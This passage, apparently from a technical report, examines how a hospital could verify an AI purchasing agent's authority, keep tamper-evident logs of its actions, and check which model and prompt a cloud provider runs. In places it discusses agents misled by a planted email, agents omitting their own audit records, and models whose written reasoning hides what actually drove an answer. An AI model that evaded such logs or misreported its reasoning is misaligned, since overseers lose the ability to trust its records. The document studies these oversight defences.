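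These speeds would be fast enough for ordering gloves, but the prototype covers much less than the hospital needs. It handles one agent, with no chain of delegation, and changing the policy means rebuilding the proof program. The three published conditions don't require anyone to have signed the private attributes, so an agent that invented its own spending limit could meet all three conditions. A practical system would also have to prove that the finance director had set the limit.

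### The state of official standards

NIST's work on agent identity and authorisation is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that more than 600 formal responses arrived and that the demonstration is now planned. In mid-November, however, the project's web page at the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". The page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". In a post based on the responses, NIST warned against a return to outdated security practices and said that many of the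 problems have troubled identity systems for decades.

The IETF has moved further, and by 9 September 2026 its working group on the identity of running software had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The work now has a formal place in the standards process, which the individual draft lacked, but it isn't yet a finished standard. The original draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards and leaves some gaps. For example, it does not specify how to turn a task such as "restock ward 6" into a list of permissions.

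*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses delegation through several agents and evidence of the user's consent. The July draft is an individual submission, so a wholesaler cannot yet expect its customers' agents to follow it.

### Vague permissions and unread approvals

People usually tell an agent what they want in ordinary language, such as "order whatever ward 6 needs, but nothing expensive". A wholesaler cannot check an order against "expensive". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the request into exact rules, which the user then reviews. The model could turn "nothing expensive" into a limit of €1,000. They consider ordinary language too unreliable to be the only control, and also recommend strict limits on the files, accounts and services an agent can reach. Those limits would still hold if the agent misunderstood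 the request or someone tricked it.

The review helps only if the user reads the rules. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. Felt and colleagues measured attention more directly in 2012 and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen while installing an Android app. In a related survey, just 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

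Frequent requests probably make this worse. If an agent asks the finance director for approval 50 times a day and one request in 500 is fraudulent, the director will see a fraudulent one about every ten working days, and by then may be clicking "approve" out of habit. Provable Authority tries to avoid this by asking only about unusual payments. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Both approaches reduce interruptions, but a mistaken approval then covers more actions.

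A click in the agent's own window is also weak evidence for an outsider, because the agent's software could report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the authorisation server to confirm the approval, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone. A confirmation from the phone shows that somebody with access to it approved the request, possibly without reading it.

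### When the screen is wrong

Even a careful reader can approve the wrong transaction if the screen shows something different from what the key signs. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the approvers' keys produced genuine signatures on an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

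The device that holds the key needs to display the payee and amount itself, using the same data that it signs. Signing a hash of the full transaction would not have helped, because people cannot read a hash. European payment rules already require banks to link each approval code to a specific amount and payee. For an agent's order, the display would also have to show conditions such as how often the agent may repeat the purchase.

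### Stolen keys and old information

A thief can use a stolen token just as its rightful holder would. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The customers had authorised Drift, so the attackers' requests came with valid tokens.

Anyone who holds a *bearer token* can use it. A safer token works only with a secret key that stays on the agent's machine, so a copy found in a log file is useless by itself. Special hardware can make the key hard to extract. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls the machine while the agent is running, because the intruder can use the hardware to sign requests.

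Revocation limits the damage, but news of it takes time to spread. To save time, a verifier may download a signed list of revoked grants and use it for a while. Blackburn and colleagues set a maximum age for the list:

```
current time - time of list <= maximum age allowed for this risk
```

Suppose the wholesaler accepts a list up to one hour old for small orders, and its current list is from 9:00. If the director revokes the grant at 9:10, small orders will still pass until 10:00. Blackburn and colleagues require a live check for a large payment or a new payee. Another option is to issue credentials that last only a few minutes. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this because the agent must keep obtaining new ones. The director can then stop the agent by blocking the next renewal.

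### What the credentials reveal

The organisation that runs the status service learns from each live check who is dealing with whom, and when. An identity provider used by many hospitals could learn a good deal about their suppliers. A downloaded list that covers thousands of credentials reveals much less, because the issuer cannot tell which entry the wholesaler looked up, but the list is more likely to be out of date.

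The credential may reveal the finance director's name, the hospital's limits and the agent's purpose to the wholesaler. Kasselman and colleagues suggest replacing these details with a meaningless code, which the service receiving it (here, the wholesaler) sends to the authorisation server to check. This hides the details from the wholesaler but reveals each use to the server. South and colleagues describe credentials that let the holder reveal only selected fields, so the glove agent could show that it acts for the hospital without naming the director. An auditor investigating a bad order would still need the name, so the hospital has to keep a record of it.

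### Actual and apparent authority

To decide who pays for the gloves, a court would check more than the signatures. It would ask whether the agent had actual authority from the hospital or, failing that, *apparent authority* (also called ostensible authority). An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have permission, because the other party's belief must come from the principal's own words or conduct.

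In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let a director act as managing director although it had never appointed him as one. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract because the board had let him appear to have the authority to make it.

If courts applied these rules to AI agents, a signed credential would be strong evidence of what the hospital had told the wholesaler.

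| Situation | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| The glove agent orders €900 worth of gloves within its grant | Yes | Yes |
| The director has told the agent to stop buying gloves but hasn't revoked the credential | No | Probably |
| The agent orders €1,200 worth, and its credential shows a €1,000 limit | No | Probably not, because the wholesaler could read the limit |
| The director revoked the grant 20 minutes ago, and the wholesaler's list is older | No | Possibly, if relying on the list was reasonable |
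| A stranger forges the hospital's signature | No | No, unless the hospital's own conduct misled the wholesaler |

A detailed credential therefore protects the hospital as well as the wholesaler, since it limits what the wholesaler can reasonably believe the agent is authorised to do. If the credential is vague, such as "may buy supplies", the hospital could have to pay for an order that its rules prohibited.

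### A valid order that nobody wanted

Suppose ward 6 has a patient with a severe latex allergy, and the clerk asks for "the usual gloves for ward 6". The glove agent finds last year's order and buys 4,000 pairs of latex gloves for €900. The chain of grants is intact, the price is within the limit, the wholesaler is on the list and nobody has revoked anything. The order passes every check in this section, although the clerk would have stopped it.

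The same thing could happen if a misleading email had influenced the agent's choice. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state the limit formally. Their proof shows that a particular request satisfies a policy, but not why the agent made the request or whether the system then carried out that same request. The wholesaler can compare the gloves it ships with the order it approved. If the agent's own software acts on the permission instead, for example by deleting old records, an outsider needs separate evidence of what it did.

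The hospital could add "nitrile only" to the glove agent's grant, and the wholesaler would then reject the latex order automatically. But somebody would have to think of the allergy before the agent placed the order.

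## What makes a record of an AI system's actions trustworthy?

When the latex gloves reach ward 6, a nurse reads the label and sends them back. The hospital wants to know whether the clerk, the software or somebody outside caused the mistake. To reconstruct the order, an auditor needs all of the following:

| What the auditor needs | Entry for the glove order |
|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights, or the supplier's version number |
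| Standing instructions | Hash of the system prompt, version 31 |
| Instruction and its source | "The usual gloves for ward 6", signed on the clerk's device at 9:02 |
| Delegation | Hashes of the three grants in force |
| Data retrieved | Last year's order; the wholesaler's catalogue page |
| Tool call | Order for 4,000 pairs of latex gloves at €900 |
| Result | The wholesaler's confirmation number |
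| Human approval | None required below €1,000 |

This record would show the auditor that the clerk never mentioned latex and that the agent had retrieved last year's order. If the log left out the retrieved data, a misleading email would be an equally good explanation. The hospital also has to keep a copy of the catalogue page, because the wholesaler may change it before anyone investigates.

Ordinary logs rarely connect these facts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that existing systems often capture isolated events without consistently recording who delegated what or what the user intended. The mail server may have a record of a message and the bank a record of a payment, but nothing shows that both came from the clerk's request. Their design passes information about the original request along with each later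 one, so an auditor can link the records.

### From a text file to a Merkle tree

The simplest log is a text file on the hospital's server. An administrator can change "latex" to "nitrile" in it, and nobody can tell that the file was edited.

A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. Each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
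```

Changing entry 1 changes h1, which changes h2 and every later hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that works this way, with optional digital signatures. But an administrator who controls the whole file can change entry 1 and recompute the hashes, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The hospital therefore has to regularly send its latest hash to someone outside, who can later check that the chain still includes it.

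Checking a single entry in a long chain is slow. To connect the first of a million entries to the latest hash, an auditor needs a hash of every entry in between, about 32 megabytes in all. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)
h56 = H(h5, h6)     h78 = H(h7, h8)
A = H(h12, h34)     B = H(h56, h78)
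root = H(A, B)
```

Here h1 to h8 are the hashes of the individual entries. Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to know whether entry 8 is in the log. The hospital supplies the entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes h7, h56 and A. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with h7 to get h78, combines that with h56 to get B, and combines B with A. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log.

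Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries and now sees a root for eight. The hospital supplies A, h56 and h78. The auditor combines A with h56, which should give the old root. The auditor then combines h56 with h78 to get B, and combines A with B, which should give the new root. If the hospital had altered entry 2 after the auditor saved the old root, A would be different, and no single value of A could produce both roots.

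### Two versions of the same log

A hospital that runs its own log could show the regulator a version with the latex order and the wholesaler's lawyers a version without it. Each version would have its own root and valid proofs, so neither reader would notice anything wrong. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this *equivocation*. The regulator and the lawyers could expose it by comparing roots, but they may have no reason to contact each other.

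Independent *witnesses* can do this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof. Readers reject any root with too few witness signatures. If they require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need at least one witness in common, and an honest witness would refuse to sign both. The operator would therefore need at least one dishonest witness to get both roots accepted, or at least three if readers require four signatures.

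The best working precedent is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created a false certificate for Google's sites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Issuers now submit certificates to public *transparency logs*, append-only lists designed to let outsiders detect alteration or removal. Symantec issued a validly signed certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in these logs in September 2015 and might never have learned of it otherwise.

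Certificate Transparency relies mainly on *monitors*, organisations that download the logs and check them, and on having several log operators. Chrome requires evidence of logging from at least two operators. The checks can detect a change to a single bit, as happened in 2021 in a log run by DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. Outside monitors noticed that the hashes no longer matched, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

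Agent records lack two advantages that certificates have. A few browser makers can force the industry to log certificates by refusing unlogged ones, but nobody has that power over hospitals' purchasing agents. Certificates are also public, so anyone can look for suspicious ones, whereas few outsiders could be allowed to read a log full of patients' details.

### SCITT and the proposals for agents

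Birkholz and colleagues' document is the IETF's attempt to extend Certificate Transparency to other kinds of record. The architecture is called SCITT, for "Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust". If the hospital used it for the glove order, the process would be:

1. The hospital signs a statement describing the order.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and its own registration policy, then adds the statement to its log.
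3. The service returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. The hospital attaches the receipt to the statement. The wholesaler can check both without contacting the service.

The service must also log its registration policy so that auditors can check whether it followed its own rules. The hospital can register the same statement with several services so that it depends less on any one of them. These extra registrations could matter if a service's signing key is stolen, because Birkholz and colleagues allow that service to roll its log back to a point before the theft.

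The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the companion specification for software interfaces as approved and awaiting publication, and another receipt format as due for consideration on 17 December. The architecture was designed around software products, and using it for agents requires agreement on what a record of an agent's action should contain.

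*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for recording whole sessions. A working version by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) has four kinds of entry: messages, tool use, reasoning and other events. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would keep such records in SCITT logs. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator sign each record and an independent "evidence custodian" run the log, on the grounds that operators can alter logs they control.

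These proposals are individual drafts, not IETF standards, and they lapse after about six months unless their authors renew them. By early December, the versions described here had all expired except Sharif's, which runs until 19 February 2027. A hospital buying a logging system now could reasonably ask for SCITT receipts, but it would have to choose its own record format.

### Integrity, order, completeness and truth

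People often call a log "tamper-proof" as if that settled whether to believe it. There are four separate things to establish:

| Property | Question about the glove order | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entry? | Hashes and signatures |
| Time order | Did the approval come before the order? | Timestamps and linked receipts |
| Completeness | Are there orders that nobody logged? | Records kept by other parties |
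| Truth | Did the agent really order what the entry states? | Independent evidence of the event |

Cryptography verifies a record's integrity very well, and it verifies time order well if the hospital registers each event promptly. Suppose an agent places an order at 10:00 and the finance director approves it at 10:05, but the record gives the approval time as 9:55. The log would show only that the approval arrived after 10:05, and the delay could have an innocent explanation, such as a slow connection. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of entries in a log may differ from the order in which people signed them.

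The wholesaler can remove the doubt by requiring each order to include the receipt for its approval. Nobody can include a receipt that doesn't exist yet, so the approval must have come first.

Neither a log nor a signature can establish that a record is true. If the hospital's software records nitrile gloves when the agent ordered latex ones, the Merkle tree will preserve the error, but the wholesaler's signed copy of the order would expose it. For actions inside the hospital, such as deleting a file, there may be no second party to keep a record. Records signed by the hardware could then provide some of the missing evidence.

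### Finding a missing entry

A hash check can detect that a log entry was altered, but not that an entry was never made, because every proof about the rest of the log remains valid. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others.

Auditors can look for missing entries by checking the log against outside records. If a wholesaler has receipts for 312 orders from a hospital and the hospital's log contains 311, somebody has to explain the difference. This works for anything that involves another organisation with its own records, unless the two organisations collude.

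Numbering the entries also helps, since a log that jumps from 4,117 to 4,119 has a gap. The numbers have to come from a component that detects every action. If the agent's software numbers only the actions it logs, the actions it leaves out won't create gaps. Missing entries at the end of the log won't create a gap either, so the system should log a message at fixed intervals even when it has done nothing.

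Hood (2026) proposes in *AGTP-LOG* that the platform running the agents sign log entries about their creation and revocation, so that an agent cannot "forge, alter, or omit its own audit records". The platform operator could still leave an entry out.

The strongest approach is to require that each action be logged before it can go ahead. The wholesaler could refuse any order that lacks a receipt from a log it trusts, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Inside the hospital, the program that holds the bank password could require a receipt before each payment. Dembowski proposes a similar checkpoint, in which software checks each action against the agent's rules before the action runs and then issues a signed receipt.

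This would make the hospital's ordering less reliable, because a failure of the logging service would stop its orders. The hospital would need an emergency procedure, which somebody could abuse to avoid the log. The checkpoint also covers only the actions that pass through it. An agent that had obtained a clerk's password could order gloves through the wholesaler's ordinary website.

### Asking the model why it acted

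If the hospital asked the assistant why it ordered latex gloves, the assistant might reply that latex offers the best protection for the price. That explanation is plausible, but the assistant would have produced it after placing the order, and the real cause may have been last year's order.

An auditor cannot assume that a model's explanation is complete, even when the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, as many do. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides prepared for an IETF meeting, lists visible reasoning that differs from the reasoning behind an action as one of the problems a record format has to address. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models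 are old by now, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

If separate software records the model's inputs and actions, the record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The auditor can also use it to run an experiment, giving the same model the same inputs 100 times, then another 100 times with last year's order removed. If the model chose latex 96 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the old order was very probably the cause. The supplier would have to keep the old model version available for such tests, and the log would have to contain everything the model had read.

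The written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the assistant had written "the clerk won't notice", the hospital would certainly want to know.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the results.

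Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period.

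These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the following dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.
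- **2 August 2030** at the latest for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, if they were already in use before the main dates. The 2026 regulation left this deadline unchanged. Other existing systems are covered only if their design changes significantly.

An assistant that drafts letters and buys gloves is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require the hospital to log the order for latex gloves. A system that decided which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk under Annex III.

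None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, so a provider could meet their wording with a text file that an administrator can edit. Technical standards may require more, and they matter because companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the Act. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on protecting logs. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and neither was final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the international draft by the German engineering association VDE, mentions access controls, secure backups and integrity, but no hash chain or other specific method.

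IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules but often cannot show that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Cost, confidentiality and surveillance

The cryptography costs very little. If the hospital's agents took a million actions a year and each full record took up 50 kilobytes, the records would need 50 gigabytes of storage and their hashes another 32 megabytes. Hiring an independent organisation to run the log, and people to investigate what it contains, would cost far more.

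Confidentiality is harder because the data an assistant retrieves may include patients' letters. A SCITT service can store hashes instead of the records, which the hospital keeps and can still erase on request. But the log then depends on the hospital's storage. If the hospital deletes its records after six months and the wholesaler sues after eight, the log will prove that a record existed but not what was in it.

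A detailed log also records what the staff do. It shows what each clerk asked for, when they stopped for lunch and how long they looked at each request before approving it, and a manager could use it to rank them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 2(11), included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets national laws and collective agreements protect workers further. The glove-buying assistant is probably not high-risk, so the clerks who use it would have to rely mainly on privacy and employment law.

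The same details can be valuable evidence. If the finance director approved 50 payments in one minute, an auditor should know that nobody really reviewed them. The hospital could replace names with codes and decode them only for a specific investigation, if both the data protection officer and a staff representative agree. It could also log low-stakes actions in less detail. Payments, changes to patient records and messages to outsiders justify a full record, while a request to reword a rota probably needs only a time and a model version.

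## Can an outsider check which model and instructions are actually running?

Suppose a cloud company runs the hospital's assistant. The company loads the fine-tuned weights and the approved system prompt, and the hospital sees only the answers. The company could switch to a smaller model to save money, compress the weights, add a line to the prompt (as someone at xAI did to Grok in 2025), or change the surrounding software to keep copies of patients' letters. A reply about an appointment might look normal after any of these changes.

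Some changes are accidental. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

Others look more like fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It compared answers from 24 of the resellers' services with the known response patterns of various models, and 11 failed the check. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% from the resellers.

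### What the answers can reveal

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that adding one line to the system prompt, claiming the model was Meta's LLaMA, made this test much less accurate. They also trained programs to tell a model's writing from that of a compressed version of the same model, but the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

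An auditor who has a copy of the promised model can do better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run that copy over each answer the service returns and measure how improbable it finds the words:

```
score = (surprise - expected surprise) / usual spread
```

Honest providers use different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method finds the temperature that best centres the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In the tests, the auditor raised an alarm when this count exceeded a threshold of five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

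The table shows how often the method caught a provider that sold Qwen3.8-27B but secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

| Secret substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

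In the bottom right case, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them sent to the older model. Heavily compressed versions also passed when the answers were short. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services. One service that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, so the test can detect that a prompt has changed the answers but can't identify what is in the prompt.

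The hospital could use this method because it has the fine-tuned weights. A customer of a closed model has no copy to compare with, but can check whether the service changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. The test found 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four of the providers about them, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace supplied these probabilities.

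The 2026 follow-up needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice that the provider had redirected customers to an entirely different model.

This kind of monitoring can't distinguish a new model from a new type of chip, and it can't detect the wrong model if the provider has used it from the first day. A dishonest provider can also learn to recognise the tests, and a letter "x" sent every hour is easy to spot. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends known test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. No test of the answers would reveal that the cloud company was copying patients' letters, because copying doesn't affect the answers.

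### Remote attestation, step by step

With remote attestation, the hospital gets evidence from the machine's hardware instead. A typical check works like this:

1. **Secure hardware.** The cloud company's processor contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. The processor also creates a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose memory the company's other software cannot read.
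2. **Measured start-up.** Before each piece of software runs, the machine hashes it and adds the hash to a *register*, which software can extend but not overwrite:

```
r1 = H(r0, hash of firmware)
r2 = H(r1, hash of operating system)
r3 = H(r2, hash of AI software)
```

3. **Fresh challenge.** The hospital sends the machine a long random number.
4. **Signed statement.** The processor signs the register values, the random number and a public key that the protected area has just created.
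5. **Comparison.** The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the register values against published *reference values* for the approved software.
6. **Encryption.** If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its request with the new public key, so only the protected area can read it.

Without the random number, the company could change the software and then present a statement made before the change. The new public key is needed because the company could otherwise forward the challenge to an approved machine and process the letters on another one.

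These measurements often cover the software but not the model. Intel's TDX technology stores measurements of the firmware and the rest of the start-up software in their own registers, and customers can add measurements to another register, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. The AI software could hash the weights and the system prompt and add both hashes to that register before it accepts any requests.

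The software has to hash the weights it actually uses. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, mentions an attack the company built that swaps a model's weights while the model is loading. If the software hashed the file on disk and an attacker then swapped the weights in memory, the hospital would receive a valid statement about a model other than the one running.

System prompts are hard to check because engineers edit them often. If the software fetches its prompt from an ordinary database after start-up, the signed statement stays the same whatever the database contains. The hospital could address this by approving only software that rejects any prompt not signed by two hospital reviewers. The statement would then show that the rule was in force, and the hospital would not need new reference values for every edit.

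The hospital can also make the check hard to skip. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists an encrypted model and a service that releases the decryption key. If the hospital controlled that service, it could release the key only to machines with the right measurements, so a machine with altered software could not load the model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used remote attestation for ordinary customers since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple records the measurements of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. If Apple ran software that was not in the log on a server, phones would not send requests to that server.

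Apple also publishes the software images, so researchers can examine the software that the measurements identify. It promises to publish them within 90 days of logging a release, or sooner if the relevant updates are out. Phones could therefore trust a bad release for weeks before an outsider could inspect it, but Apple could not later remove the log entry unnoticed.

Apple designed the system for privacy, and outsiders can learn less from it about the model. Apple protects model files from tampering as it does code, but its list of what it publishes for inspection includes the operating system, applications and other executable files, not the weights. A user can be fairly confident that the server won't keep a message, but can't study the model that answers it.

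The user still relies on Apple, which designs the chip, writes the software and makes the phone that performs the check. To make tampering harder, Apple takes detailed images of the servers' components before sealing the servers, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the servers reach the data centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's account of its controls over this process for the year to April 2026, and Apple (2026) published the report.

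In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every machine in this part of the fleet. Attestation of components that could leak users' data depends on at least two *roots of trust* (parts that the verifier has to take on faith) from independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

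### Google's system and the cost of confidential GPUs

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Its own servers check each other's measurements, and a server that passes receives a secret key. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the phone then checks that the server has this key. Google publishes hashes of the server software in a ledger, but at launch it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it had promised to.

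The difference matters if the verifier doesn't trust the operator. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system, and the firm's consultants spent 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but cannot protect them if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose their data, for example by approving a modified server. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that protects part of the system.

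Other organisations can rent or buy GPUs with similar protection, usually called *confidential computing*. The cost depends heavily on the set-up:

- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% less output from NVIDIA's H100 chip. The loss shrank when the chip handled more or longer requests at once.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% longer for replies from one model and 27–30% longer from another.
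- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, lost only 1–3% of output on the newer B200 when they configured it carefully, but 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure.

A hospital that drafts a few thousand letters a day could bear even the higher costs. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a particular model without requiring anyone to trust the hardware, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

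### A certificate for each answer

Attestation normally describes a machine. If a patient complains about a letter six months later, the hospital may need to show which model wrote that particular letter. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a certificate for every answer, signed by a *TPM*, a small security chip found in most modern computers. It would contain:

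- the time;
- hashes of the request and the answer;
- a hash that identifies the model's weights;
- the device's identifier;
- how far the weights were compressed;
- the version of the software that ran the model.

An auditor would check a certificate in five steps:

1. Trace the security chip's certificate back to its manufacturer.
2. Check the chip's signature.
3. Compare the machine's start-up measurements with approved values.
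4. Compare the hash of the weights with the one the model's developer published.
5. Hash the disputed letter and compare the result with the hash of the answer.

The third step is essential because the chip signs whatever hashes the software gives it. Altered software could run a cheap model and submit the hash of an expensive one, and the other four steps would still succeed.

The proposal is a specification, with no reported trial of the certificates, and Vinjam has patents pending on some parts of the wider design. The list of fields has no separate entry for the system prompt. The hospital would want to add one, since changing the prompt can alter a letter as much as changing the model can. The hospital would also have to keep the exact text of each letter, because correcting a single comma would make the fifth step fail.

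### What a valid statement depends on

All of this relies on the manufacturer's keys. Someone who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip may be able to sign statements about software that the chip never ran.

In autumn 2025, several research teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to defeat protections in certain Intel and AMD processors. In some cases the attacker could forge attestation statements, and one team showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks, and neither announced a fix at the time. Customers therefore still depend on guards, locked rooms and hardware inventories. These measures offer the hospital little protection if it suspects the cloud company itself, which controls access to the building.

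Anderson and colleagues think some trust in the hardware's maker is unavoidable for now. Calculating on encrypted data is possible but far too slow for a modern AI model, so the chip has to work on readable data. Whoever designs the chip could add a hidden way to copy that data out.

A matching hash also shows only that the program is the expected one. That program may still have a bug or a deliberate flaw, so somebody has to inspect it. Most reviewers read the *source code*, the version that programmers write, but attestation measures the compiled version that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may include the date or a folder name. When the files differ, reviewers can't confirm that the published source produced the measured program.

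A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same hash. If a university, a regulator and a rival company each did this and got the hash that the cloud company's machine reports, the hospital would not have to trust the company's compilation. Apple publishes all the compiled software for its servers but only part of the source code, so researchers have to examine much of it in compiled form, which is harder to read.

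Model weights have no readable source code. The closest equivalent is a training run that others can repeat exactly, as Gensyn's OPEN-1B project allows. Even if repeating the run confirms that the model is the correct one, it could still have hidden aims.

### Depending on the chip maker

Suppose the hospital is in Europe and the cloud company uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. With attestation, the hospital no longer has to take the cloud company's word for what is running, and a bribed technician at the data centre can do less damage. But the hospital now relies on two American manufacturers. Either one could stop certifying the hospital's machines or end security updates, and a government could order it to do so.

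Even with attestation, the hospital still lacks sovereignty over the system. It can discover that the company has changed the model and stop sending it letters, but it can't make the company restore the old one.

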